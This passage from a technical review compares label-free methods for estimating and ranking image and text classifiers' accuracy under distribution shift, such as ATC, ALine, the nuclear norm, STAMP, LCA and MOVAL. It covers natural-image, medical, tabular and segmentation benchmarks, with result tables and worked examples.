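ATC's scores of 0.220 on noisy CIFAR-10 images and 0.951 on CIFAR-10-C are compatible because the first covers only Gaussian noise at the highest severity, while the second covers all 19 kinds of corruption at all five severities. Severity alone doesn't explain the low score, since ATC had a ρ of 0.937 on ImageNet images with the heaviest blur in Deng and colleagues' test, and 0.933 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity in Yu and colleagues'. Something about Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 seems to be the problem.

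On iWildCam, Deng and colleagues ranked models by macro F1, which gives every class equal weight, while Yu and colleagues ranked them by accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs are empty, five show ocelots and five show tapirs. A classifier that calls every photograph empty has 90% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.32. A second classifier recognizes all ten animals but also reports ocelots in eight empty photographs and tapirs in seven. It has 85% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.68. The two measures rank these classifiers in opposite orders, so no single score could match both rankings. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) uses macro F1 to study shifts in tabular data, arguing that accuracy may not be sensitive enough when a shift also makes the classes unbalanced.

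The choice of classifiers in each pool may matter more than the use of macro F1. Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate, which can produce some very poor classifiers that are easy to rank last. Yu and colleagues followed the standard WILDS training settings and started every network from pretrained weights. Macro F1 might also help the nuclear norm, which gives higher scores to classifiers that predict many classes. But in Deng and colleagues' test on iWildCam, MaNo and average confidence have an even higher ρ (0.931 and 0.912) without measuring the spread of predictions over the classes, and class entropy, which does measure it, has a negative ρ.

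The two DomainNet figures come from different tests. Yu and colleagues compute ρ for each target and then average, so differences in difficulty between styles can't raise it. Deng and colleagues report one ρ for a single target set. Their checkpoints come from a study of domain adaptation, in which networks also learn from unlabeled target images. *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* used DomainNet models trained with nine such methods and found that scores based on source accuracy became less useful. This is probably because adaptation improves target accuracy without a matching gain on the source data. It could explain why ATC does worse than the nuclear norm in Deng and colleagues' test but better in Yu and colleagues'.

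Some differences may be mistakes. On Camelyon17, the 2024 SoftmaxCorr paper reports a ρ of −0.111 for ATC, and the 2025 paper, which shares three authors with it, reports 0.111. Both list 45 models and the same ρ for average confidence, 0.192, so one of the ATC figures probably has the wrong sign. With 45 models, either value is compatible with no correlation.

### Source accuracy as a baseline

Like *ODP-Bench*, Deng and colleagues' paper doesn't report how well source accuracy alone would rank the models. This baseline is often very strong. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested the straight-line relationship that ALine relies on, using more than 3,000 models. On a probit scale, the line had an R² of 0.996 on ImageNet-V2, 0.997 on CIFAR-10.2, 0.991 on CINIC-10 and 0.984 on FMoW. On CIFAR-10.2, nearest-neighbor classifiers and other older methods followed the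 same line as neural networks. Changing the training time or using as little as 1% of the training data only moved models along the line.

The exceptions to the correlation between source and target accuracy include Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and the tumor patches of Camelyon17, where ATC failed in Deng and colleagues' test. Among the Camelyon17 detectors with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95%. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. A hospital therefore can't rely on source accuracy to choose a tumor detector.

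ATC and DoC both start from source accuracy. If a shift lowers every model's estimate by about the same amount, both methods still rank the models by source accuracy, so a high ρ doesn't show that the target data helped.

*What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* reports the missing baseline for nearly the same pools that Deng and colleagues tested. The table shows that paper's ρ for source accuracy, ATC and SoftmaxCorr, and the nuclear norm's ρ from the 2025 paper.

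| Target data | Source accuracy | ATC | SoftmaxCorr | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.954 | 0.994 | 0.921 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.866 | 0.952 | 0.821 | 0.727 |
| ObjectNet | 0.619 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.593 | 0.830 | 0.964 | 0.839 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.505 | 0.981 | 0.935 | 0.975 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.452 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.942 |
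| ImageNet, heavy blur | 0.637 | 0.937 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy noise | 0.641 | 0.219 | 0.931 | 0.939 |

In the top three rows, source accuracy ranks the models better than either SoftmaxCorr or the nuclear norm, so someone with source labels would have done better without those estimators. On the other sets, both rank the models much better than source accuracy does. ATC improves on source accuracy in every row but the last, where the models' confidence on noisy images made its ranking much worse.

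The size of these gains depends on the zero-shot models in the pool. These models don't follow the same line between source and shifted accuracy as ordinary classifiers, or even share one line among themselves, so source accuracy predicts shifted accuracy poorly across the mixed pool. It would probably do better in a pool of only ordinary classifiers, leaving estimators less room to improve on it.

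Results for DoC may show how much source accuracy contributes, because Deng and colleagues include it in the estimate and Yu and colleagues apparently leave it out. On ImageNet-R, DoC has a ρ of 0.953 in Deng and colleagues' study and 0.338 in Yu and colleagues' study. On ImageNet-V2, the figures are much closer, at 0.988 and 0.958. This may be because models with higher source accuracy lose less accuracy on ImageNet-V2. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a model with 60% source accuracy loses 13.6 points and one with 80% loses 11.4, so the size of the drop alone would rank the models correctly. The comparison is only suggestive, because the pools of models also differ.

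### A score that never uses the target data

A partial correlation measures how much a score adds to source accuracy. If a, b and c are the correlations between score and target accuracy, source and target accuracy, and score and source accuracy, then

partial correlation = (a − b·c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

A score can have a ρ of 0.90 with target accuracy and still add little information beyond source accuracy. For example, if source accuracy has a ρ of 0.94 with target accuracy and 0.95 with the score, the partial correlation between the score and target accuracy, controlling for source accuracy, is only 0.07.

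Mahbub and Biswas (2026) report this measure for STAMP, a score they calculate entirely from source images. They take 2,000 pairs of images from the same class and 2,000 from different classes, and for each pair they compute the squared difference between the model's two sets of probabilities. STAMP is one minus the ratio of the average for matching pairs to the average for the other pairs. It is high when a model's output depends more on the class than on incidental details. For chest X-rays, a matching pair is two images of the same patient from different visits. One of their X-ray models, a DenseNet-121, has averages of 0.00477 for matching pairs and 0.02199 for the others, which gives a score of 0.783.

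Their results for 27 ImageNet models, published in September 2026, are as follows.

| Target data | ρ | Partial ρ, controlling for ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Dollar Street | 0.940 | 0.804 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.928 | 0.755 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.905 | 0.662 |

The text of the paper also gives 0.935 for the partial correlation on ObjectNet. Dollar Street contains photographs from households with different incomes around the world. ImageNet accuracy alone has a ρ of 0.902 there, so STAMP's 0.940 is a fairly small improvement. The partial correlations show that STAMP adds information to source accuracy on all five datasets. But a ρ above 0.9 in a many-model test isn't evidence that a score detects anything about the shift, because STAMP gives each model the same value whatever the target data is. For the same reason, a company can't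 use STAMP to find which of its sites has a problem.

Mahbub and Biswas also ranked 44 chest X-ray models on four outside collections. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a patient with a disease a higher score than a patient without it. The average ρ was 0.727 for AUROC on the source data, 0.715 for STAMP, 0.380 for ATC and 0.320 for the agreement method. A hospital with labeled source X-rays would have ranked the models slightly better by source AUROC than by STAMP, and much better than by ATC or the agreement method, which both need target data. STAMP still added information beyond source AUROC. On a collection from Vietnam, its ρ was 0.855, and 0.545 after controlling for source AUROC. The test may be unfair to ATC, which estimates accuracy for models that predict a single class. These models score 14 findings separately, and an X-ray can show several at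 once.

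## Whether rankings hold across architectures and pretrained models

The model pools in the two large tests differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell which difference changed the results. A few smaller studies changed one thing at a time, such as the training method, pretraining or network design, and compared the estimators again.

### Training methods

The four training methods that Yu and colleagues tried on PACS changed the average ρ only slightly but reordered the estimators considerably. Besides Mixup, the methods were RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most so that it has to learn others; SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps; and CORAL, which makes the features of different training styles statistically similar.

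| Estimator | Ordinary training | RSC | Mixup | SWAD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
| Neighborhood invariance | 0.825 | 0.728 | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.740 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| ATC | 0.708 | 0.744 | 0.784 | 0.698 | 0.740 |
| COTT | 0.636 | 0.785 | 0.831 | 0.704 | 0.770 |
| COT | 0.498 | 0.534 | 0.804 | 0.605 | 0.599 |
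| MaNo | 0.489 | 0.788 | 0.610 | 0.589 | 0.460 |

Agreement ranks first with every training method, but the order below it changes with the training method. COTT ranks fifth of these seven with ordinary training and second with Mixup. MaNo ranks last in four columns and second in the RSC column.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the four methods narrow the gap between training and target data, which would make accuracy easier to predict. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with the results for SWAD and CORAL, which slightly lower the average once MDE's sign is corrected. Some of the changes may also be noise, since each value is an average over only four target styles.

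### Pretraining and network design

The PACS classifiers started from three kinds of pretraining. Supervised pretraining uses ImageNet's labels, MoCo trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same photograph, and CLIP trains a network to match photographs with captions. For ATC, neighborhood invariance and COTT, ρ was lowest with supervised pretraining and highest with CLIP, but agreement did best with supervised pretraining.

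Yu and colleagues offer two untested explanations. Networks that start from MoCo and CLIP may be less overconfident and better calibrated because MoCo and CLIP don't learn directly from class labels. For agreement, they suggest that it matches accuracy more closely after supervised pretraining. These explanations seem to conflict, because that match depends on calibration, and the first implies that MoCo and CLIP should produce the better calibrated networks.

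Yu and colleagues also compared two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-B/16. Most estimators had a lower ρ among the ViT-B/16 models, with ATC the exception. They conclude that larger models are generally harder to assess and that confidence-based methods deserve more study as models grow. But ViT-B/16 is a transformer and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of design.

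Both comparisons use only ten models per target style for each kind of pretraining, five ResNet-50s and five ViT-B/16s. Suppose every model of one design is more accurate than every model of the other. A score that orders the designs correctly but the seeds within each design at random has an average ρ of 0.76, and one that reverses the designs has −0.76. If a score reverses the designs on just one of the four styles, its average over the styles falls from 0.76 to 0.38. A large difference between two kinds of pretraining could therefore come from ranking the two designs wrongly on a single style.

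### ConvNeXt and the zero-shot models

In the one-model tests by Deng and colleagues, most of the nuclear norm's lead over ATC on ImageNet-C comes from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The table gives R² for all five ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-C, and for ConvNeXt on the 3D corruptions. The two CLIP models are zero-shot.

| Score | ViT | DenseNet | ConvNeXt | CLIP with ViT | CLIP with ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt, 3D corruptions |
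|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.976 |
| COT | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.957 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Class transport distance | 0.868 | 0.970 | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.927 | 0.791 |
| Information maximization | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.449 | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.962 |
| ATC | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.409 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| Average confidence | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.543 | 0.930 | 0.964 | 0.969 |
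| Negative entropy | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.355 | 0.931 | 0.957 | 0.939 |
| MaNo | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.391 | 0.861 | 0.900 | 0.936 |
| Average energy | 0.670 | 0.976 | 0.269 | 0.883 | 0.758 | 0.794 |

Without ConvNeXt, ATC and the nuclear norm would look almost equally good on ImageNet-C, averaging 0.972 and 0.985 over the other four classifiers. Including ConvNeXt lowers ATC's average to 0.859 but the nuclear norm's only to 0.981.

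Network design alone can't explain ATC's failure, because ATC has an R² of 0.976 for the CLIP model that also uses a ConvNeXt network. The type of corruption matters too, since ATC reaches 0.982 on the 3D corruptions for the ConvNeXt classifier on which it failed. Deng and colleagues don't identify the cause. ConvNeXt's confidence may follow its accuracy within each kind of corruption, but be higher for some kinds than for others at the same accuracy. The 19 kinds in ImageNet-C would then scatter more widely around a single line than the six 3D kinds, four of which are blurs.

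Adding dispersity to a confidence score doesn't always prevent this failure. Information maximization subtracts the average entropy of individual predictions, which predicts ConvNeXt's accuracy poorly, and its R² falls to 0.449. The R² of class transport distance, which doesn't use confidence, remains at 0.918.

The ranking changes only slightly for the zero-shot models. The nuclear norm has the highest R² on ImageNet-C for all three ordinary classifiers but for neither CLIP model, though it trails the best score there by at most 0.017. The R² of average energy varies much more with the classifier. On the 3D corruptions, it is 0.081 for the ordinary ViT and 0.912 for CLIP with a ViT.

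### Agreement among copies of one pretrained model

Many developers now build classifiers by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training it briefly on their own labeled data. Fine-tuning can cause problems for the agreement method, which works only if the models make different mistakes.

Suppose two networks sort inputs into two classes, each with 90% accuracy on the source data and 70% on the target data. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the source examples and 58% of the target examples, so agreement falls along with accuracy. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every example in both sets, even though their accuracy drops.

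Fine-tuned copies of one model may be closer to the second case, because their weights stay near the same starting point. If so, their agreement falls little after a shift, and ALine fits a line close to the diagonal, where target accuracy equals source accuracy. On the diagonal, the 90% source accuracy from the earlier ALine example would give a target estimate of 90% instead of about 77%.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which shares three authors with the original ALine paper, tested three ways to make the copies differ. The researchers gave each copy a different random last layer (its head), shuffled the training examples, or trained each copy on a different random tenth of the data. For images, they kept a CLIP model's features fixed and trained only the head. For text, they fine-tuned all the weights of two fairly small language models,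 GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M.

The table gives ALine-D's errors as a percentage of the true value, so an estimate of 55% for a true accuracy of 50% counts as an error of 10%. These figures are not comparable with mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points. In the question-answering tasks, models trained on one collection of passages find answers in passages from Amazon reviews or Reddit. In SNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another.

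| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10-C | Questions, Amazon | Questions, Reddit | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random head | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Random heads had the lowest error on all four tasks. With the other two methods, the agreement line lay much closer to the diagonal, as expected if the copies shared their mistakes. The choice of method mattered less in some other tests. All three methods worked for language models that wrote out their answers instead of selecting a passage. Any one of them was also enough for networks trained from scratch for up to 200 epochs, presumably because long training lets the networks diverge.

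Random heads also didn't always make the estimates accurate. When the researchers fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights, random heads still gave an average estimation error of 29.4% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 33.6% for data subsets and 70.0% for data order.

They then compared ALine with other estimators, using random heads throughout. For text, they also mixed models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families. These families had different pretraining data, but their accuracies lay on one line, and the agreements between them lay close to it. Earlier work had found that image models with different pretraining follow different lines, so they used only CLIP for images. The next table gives some of their results, again as percentage errors. The second column is the R² of the agreement line.

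| Target data | Agreement R² | ALine-S | ATC | Average confidence | DoC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Above 0.95 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 17.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Above 0.95 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 22.2 |
| FMoW | Above 0.95 | 7.3 | 12.2 | 19.9 | 8.8 | 141.3 |
| OfficeHome, product images | Above 0.95 | 11.8 | 84.2 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 39.9 |
| Questions, Amazon | Above 0.95 | 4.9 | 24.4 | 34.9 | 7.3 | 26.5 |
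| SNLI | Above 0.95 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet-C, glass blur | 0.87 | 71.8 | 16.0 | 74.1 | 59.6 | 100.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 56.7 | 42.8 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 41.9 |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 57.3 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

How well the agreement line fits is a good guide to whether ALine or ATC will be more accurate. In the full results, ALine-S had a lower error than ATC on 14 of the 16 targets where R² was above 0.95. ATC had a lower error than both versions of ALine on ten of the 12 targets with a weaker fit. A user can compute this R² without labels and choose the estimator accordingly, although nobody has yet tested this rule on new data. ATC may still be far off when the fit is weak. Its error on Gaussian noise was 42.8%.

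ALine also needs some fine-tuning. The straight-line pattern was weak among checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B that had not been fine-tuned. Training CLIP heads on only ten labeled CIFAR-10 images per class was enough to produce the pattern.

All the language models in these estimates date from 2023 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that newer models agree with each other more than older ones do. This could weaken agreement methods if newer models also share more errors, but the study did not test accuracy estimation.

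*Operadic consistency* (2026) uses a different method, which scores how consistent a model's own answers are on questions that require several reasoning steps. To test whether a fitted line carries over to a new language model, the researchers fitted a line from score to accuracy on eleven models, used it to estimate the accuracy of a twelfth, and repeated this for every model on four datasets. The average error was 3.0 points and the largest was 13.1. Fitting the line requires the eleven models' true accuracies on the same dataset, so the method can estimate a new model's accuracy on a dataset where other models' accuracies are known, but it can't assess models on a dataset without labels.

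### Pools that mix ordinary and vision-language models

One of the best predictors of accuracy on shifted data can become one of the worst when the pool of models changes. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) studied 36 ordinary ImageNet classifiers and 39 vision-language models. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 23.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, while a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 network has 57.9% and 33.2%. Ranking these two by source accuracy would pick the worse one for sketches.

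Shi and colleagues propose a score that measures how serious a model's mistakes are on labeled source data. The idea is that a model that mistakes an ostrich for a crane has probably learned something about its body, while one that mistakes it for a lion may be relying on the grass in the background. LCA stands for lowest common ancestor, the smallest group in a hierarchy of classes that contains both the correct class and the predicted one. The distance between the two classes is

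distance = I(correct class) − I(lowest common ancestor)

where I is −log₂ of the share of all classes that belong to the group. For a single class among K, I is log₂ K, so the distance equals log₂ of the number of classes in the common group. A group of eight classes gives a distance of 3, and a group of all 1,000 ImageNet classes gives about 10. The score is the average distance over the model's mistakes, and lower is better.

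The next table shows ρ for source accuracy within each family and in the mixed pool. The last column shows ρ for the LCA score in the mixed pool. These are absolute values, so the signs of the smallest ones are unknown.

| Target data | Source accuracy, ordinary classifiers | Source accuracy, vision-language models | Source accuracy, all 75 | LCA, all 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.947 | 0.517 |
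| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.092 | 0.923 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.887 | 0.943 | 0.042 | 0.911 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.037 | 0.888 |
| ObjectNet | 0.927 | 0.982 | 0.339 | 0.967 |

Within each family, source accuracy ranks the models well on all five targets. In the mixed pool, it is nearly useless on three of the five, because the vision-language models lose much less accuracy after a shift. This supports the suspicion that the zero-shot models in Deng and colleagues' pool made source accuracy look weak and the estimators' advantage over it look larger.

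LCA's advantage also depends on mixing ordinary classifiers with vision-language models. Among ordinary classifiers alone, its ρ is slightly lower than that of source accuracy on every target, and among vision-language models alone, it is higher only on ImageNet-A. Like STAMP, LCA doesn't use the target data, so it can't show which site has a problem.

Shi and colleagues also compared errors in estimated accuracy. They rescaled their data to make the lowest value 0 and the highest 1, so the errors below are apparently fractions of the observed range, not of 100 percentage points. Each value is an average over the five targets, calculated from their results. The values are best compared within a column, because the range differs between pools.

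| Method | Ordinary classifiers | Vision-language models | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 0.086 | 0.067 | 0.183 |
| LCA | 0.091 | 0.070 | 0.104 |
| Average confidence | 0.212 | 0.086 | 0.146 |
| ALine-S | 0.234 | 0.088 | 0.142 |
| ALine-D | 0.370 | 0.208 | 0.246 |

Source accuracy has the lowest error within each family but ranks fourth of five in the mixed pool. LCA ranks first in that pool, although it has the largest error of the five methods on ImageNet-V2 (0.162, compared with 0.040 for source accuracy).

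This comparison favors source accuracy and LCA, because turning either into an estimate requires a line fitted to models with known target accuracy, while average confidence and ALine need no target labels. The comparison may also be unfair to ALine because accuracies and agreements were rescaled separately instead of probit-transformed, which could break the match between the accuracy and agreement lines. This might explain why ALine-D comes last in every column here, although Baek and colleagues found it accurate to about 2 points on ImageNet-V2.

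### Which orderings survive a change of model

The nuclear norm and COT are fairly consistently the best scores for tracking one model's accuracy across corruptions. Both have an R² of at least 0.957 for all five ImageNet classifiers on both sets of corruptions. The ranking of the other scores varies by classifier, and ATC can be nearly as good as the nuclear norm for one and far worse for another. Someone with a new classifier could corrupt their own labeled source images and check how well each score tracks the classifier's accuracy on them, which would probably have revealed the ConvNeXt problem.

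Agreement remained the best method for choosing among models on PACS under all four changes of training method, but it needs models that make different mistakes. Whether the nuclear norm or ATC does better depends on the pool of models, as the two large many-model tests showed, and so does the usefulness of source accuracy. A hospital choosing among detectors with different pretraining could first rank the detectors within each pretraining family, then label a small sample of its own slides to compare the best detector from each.

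## Tests on medical, tabular and detection data

Most of the comparisons so far use photographs of everyday objects, and most measure accuracy. Hospital data often have very uneven classes, and the shifts come from real scanners and clinics. As on iWildCam, a classifier can have high accuracy and still make the errors that matter most. In one collection of 4,365 skin-lesion images, 4,331 show ordinary moles and 34 show melanomas, so a classifier that calls every image a mole is 99.2% accurate but misses every melanoma.

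Researchers therefore also use measures calculated separately for each class. For melanoma, sensitivity is the share of actual melanomas that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its melanoma predictions that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

### Calibrating each class separately

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates these measures as well as accuracy. It adapts temperature scaling, DoC and ATC by fitting a separate correction for each predicted class. A single correction would fit neither common nor rare classes, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one.

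Suppose a classifier predicts "mole" for 900 of 1,000 validation images, with 95% average confidence and 92% accuracy. It predicts "melanoma" for the other 100, with 60% average confidence and 70% accuracy. Overall, average confidence is 1.7 points above accuracy, so ordinary DoC subtracts 1.7 points from average confidence on new data. At a new clinic, half the predictions are "melanoma", but confidence and accuracy within each predicted class stay the same. True accuracy is 81%. Ordinary DoC estimates 75.8%, while class-specific DoC estimates exactly 81%.

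This example is favorable. When melanomas become more common, a "mole" prediction usually becomes less reliable, and the correction doesn't account for that unless confidence also falls. In an extreme test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from only the two rarest training classes, class-specific calibration reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most uses.

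To estimate F1, MOVAL replaces the unknown counts with sums of calibrated probabilities. For one class,

estimated F1 = 2 · (expected correct predictions of the class) / (number of predictions of the class + expected number of true members)

If 10 of 100 images are predicted to be melanoma with a calibrated probability of 0.7 each, 7 of those predictions are expected to be correct. If each of the other 90 images has a 3% probability of melanoma, the expected number of melanomas is 9.7 and the estimated F1 is 71%. If the true rate among those 90 images is 8%, F1 is only 58%. The same mistake puts the accuracy estimate off by only 4.5 points, which helps explain why F1 is harder to estimate. MOVAL also handles these small probabilities crudely. For most of its methods, it divides the probability not assigned to the predicted class equally among the other classes, however rare they are.

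### Corruptions and real clinics

The researchers trained classifiers on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and tested each on 95 corruptions. They also trained a seven-class skin-lesion classifier on one collection and tested it on seven others from different institutions.

The table gives the average error in percentage points without and with class-specific calibration. The last two columns were calculated from the paper's detailed results. All figures average over four ways of scoring confidence. The F1 and sensitivity rows also average over temperature scaling, DoC and both forms of ATC, and the precision and AUROC rows also average over temperature scaling and DoC.

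| Measure and method | All 197 shifts | 190 corruptions | 7 skin-lesion collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ATC | 4.38 → 3.50 | 4.3 → 3.4 | 7.3 → 5.7 |
| Accuracy, ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 → 2.93 | 4.4 → 2.8 | 6.7 → 5.2 |
| Accuracy, DoC | 10.40 → 9.76 | 10.3 → 9.6 | 14.2 → 14.0 |
| F1 | 21.25 → 13.95 | 20.6 → 13.4 | 39.7 → 28.5 |
| Sensitivity | 20.40 → 14.96 | 19.9 → 14.6 | 32.6 → 26.1 |
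| Precision | 31.23 → 26.99 | 31.7 → 27.3 | 19.5 → 19.8 |
| AUROC | 9.19 → 6.04 | 8.9 → 5.7 | 16.8 → 16.6 |

The overall figures mostly describe corruptions, because the seven real collections make up less than 4% of the shifts. On those collections, class-specific calibration improved ATC by about 1.5 points but barely changed DoC, precision or AUROC. The F1 estimates still had an error of 28.5 points, which is too large for them to be used to distinguish a useful melanoma detector from a poor one.

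Some of the F1 error probably comes from the true values, which are imprecise for classes with few images. One of the seven collections has only three basal cell carcinomas and two dermatofibromas among 613 images. Measured sensitivity for dermatofibroma can only be 0%, 50% or 100% there, so even a perfect estimate of the classifier's long-run sensitivity could be far from the measured value.

MOVAL's recommended version averages the calibrated probabilities from three methods. On the real skin-lesion collections, this ensemble had an error of 3.9 points for accuracy and 23.2 for F1. The paper reports a 43% reduction in accuracy error for real-world classification, which matches a comparison with temperature-scaled ATC based on ordinary confidence (6.9 points). The entropy version of ATC, which Garg and colleagues had already proposed, had an error of 5.5 points after temperature scaling,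 so the reduction relative to it is 29%. The researchers combined different methods for different tasks and measures, so a user with a new task would have to choose a combination without target labels. They did not test COT or the agreement methods.

### Outlining organs and lesions in scans

The same paper covers segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a scan, for example to outline a brain lesion. Accuracy is almost useless here because nearly all pixels are background, so the researchers estimated F1 for the outlined region, also called the Dice score. They trained each network on heart, prostate or brain scans from a single site or scanner, then tested it on altered scans from that source and on scans from elsewhere.

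| Scans | Average confidence, altered | ATC, altered | MOVAL ensemble, altered | Average confidence, real | ATC, real | MOVAL ensemble, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (4 other sites) | 17.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Prostate (5 other datasets) | 12.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions (12 other scanners) | 23.2 | 15.3 | 2.1 | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |

The ensemble was accurate on real heart and prostate scans. On brain lesions, its error was 2.1 points for altered scans but 25.5 points for scans from other scanners. The altered scans are made from the validation patients' scans, so they show the same lesions with a changed appearance. The 565 scans from other scanners also show new patients, some of whose lesions may be of kinds that the network detects poorly. A hospital that tested the ensemble only on altered copies of its own brain scans would not have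 seen the larger error.

The paper's average error for three-dimensional scans, 7.74 points, combines the four ensemble values for prostate and brain scans, so it describes none of them well. The total of 6,572 test settings also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because the settings come from 449 distinct shifts, and only 28 of these come from real outside collections, sites or scanners. The total counts each shift five times, once per measure, and adds 4,327 settings that repeat tests with less validation data or other training methods.

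The repeated tests are still useful for planning. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble needed roughly 60 labeled validation images per class to give stable estimates. For rarer classes, the researchers suggest fitting one correction to a group of classes with similar numbers of predictions.

### Counting distant images as errors

A network can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, extended ATC with a check for such images. They compute the average distance between a target image's features and those of its 25 nearest training images. If this average is above the 99th percentile of the averages for validation images, they count the image as an error, whatever the classifier's confidence. Their best version uses a separate distance threshold for each predicted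 class.

If 700 of 1,000 target images are above ATC's confidence threshold but 120 of those are too far from the training data, the distance check lowers the estimate from 70% to 58%. On unshifted data, only about 1% of images fail the check, so it lowers the estimate by at most about one percentage point. The check never raises an estimate, which is often helpful because estimators tend to overestimate accuracy on natural shifts.

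Roschewitz and Glocker ran tests on 13 tasks, with 18 to 259 models for each. The table gives the MAE for some of these tasks, with one temperature and one confidence threshold per model.

| Source and target data | ATC | ATC with distance check | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumor patches) | 6.86 | 4.71 | 3.07 |
| PathMNIST (tissue from another site) | 2.67 | 1.14 | 9.90 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 6.02 | 3.86 | 2.36 |
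| FMoW (satellite images) | 2.72 | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 7.15 | 9.13 | 7.72 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch | 6.05 | 3.28 | 4.62 |
| Living-17, new subclasses | 17.98 | 14.45 | 18.95 |
| PACS, photographs to other styles | 45.98 | 26.21 | 12.61 |
| MNIST digits to house numbers | 49.52 | 15.96 | 15.17 |

The median reduction in error was 30% compared with ATC and 27% compared with COT. The check helped on the tissue, cell and satellite data, but not on iWildCam, where the validation set lacked some species and so the distance thresholds were poorly chosen. On PACS, it rejected many drawings and paintings that the classifier had labeled correctly. The Fréchet distance had the same problem with Caltech's pictures.

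COT's error of 2.04 points on the FMoW satellite images is lower than the 8.02 points it had in Li and colleagues' tests of FRAP. The two tests used different models, and theirs included partly trained ones, so COT's poor result there may not hold for fully trained classifiers.

The distance check also lowered plain agreement's average error on all 12 datasets tested, by a median of 13%, although the difference on iWildCam could be chance. On Camelyon17's tumor patches, agreement with the check had an average error of 3.62 points, lower than ATC with the check. But in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, agreement ranked Camelyon17 detectors mostly in the wrong order, so its low error here doesn't justify using it to choose a detector.

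### Choosing among six chest X-ray models

In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) used chest X-rays to test a score for ranking models, which would suit a hospital that wants to choose a model rather than estimate its accuracy. They compared five medical vision-language models and the general-purpose CLIP on detecting pneumonia. The source data came from one of three American collections (MIMIC-CXR, NIH ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert). The target was always PadChest, a collection from another institution, on which they measured true performance by AUROC.

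The score builds on SUDO, an earlier method for evaluating medical AI without labels:

1. Sort the target images by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into equal groups, for example ten.
2. Label every image in a group "healthy", add an equal number of source images that do show pneumonia, and train a simple classifier on the model's features. Measure its AUROC on held-out source images.
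3. Label the same group "pneumonia", add healthy source images, and train and test another classifier.
4. Subtract one AUROC from the other. If the group is nearly all healthy or nearly all ill, one of the two labelings is mostly right and the difference is large. If the group is mixed, the difference is near zero.

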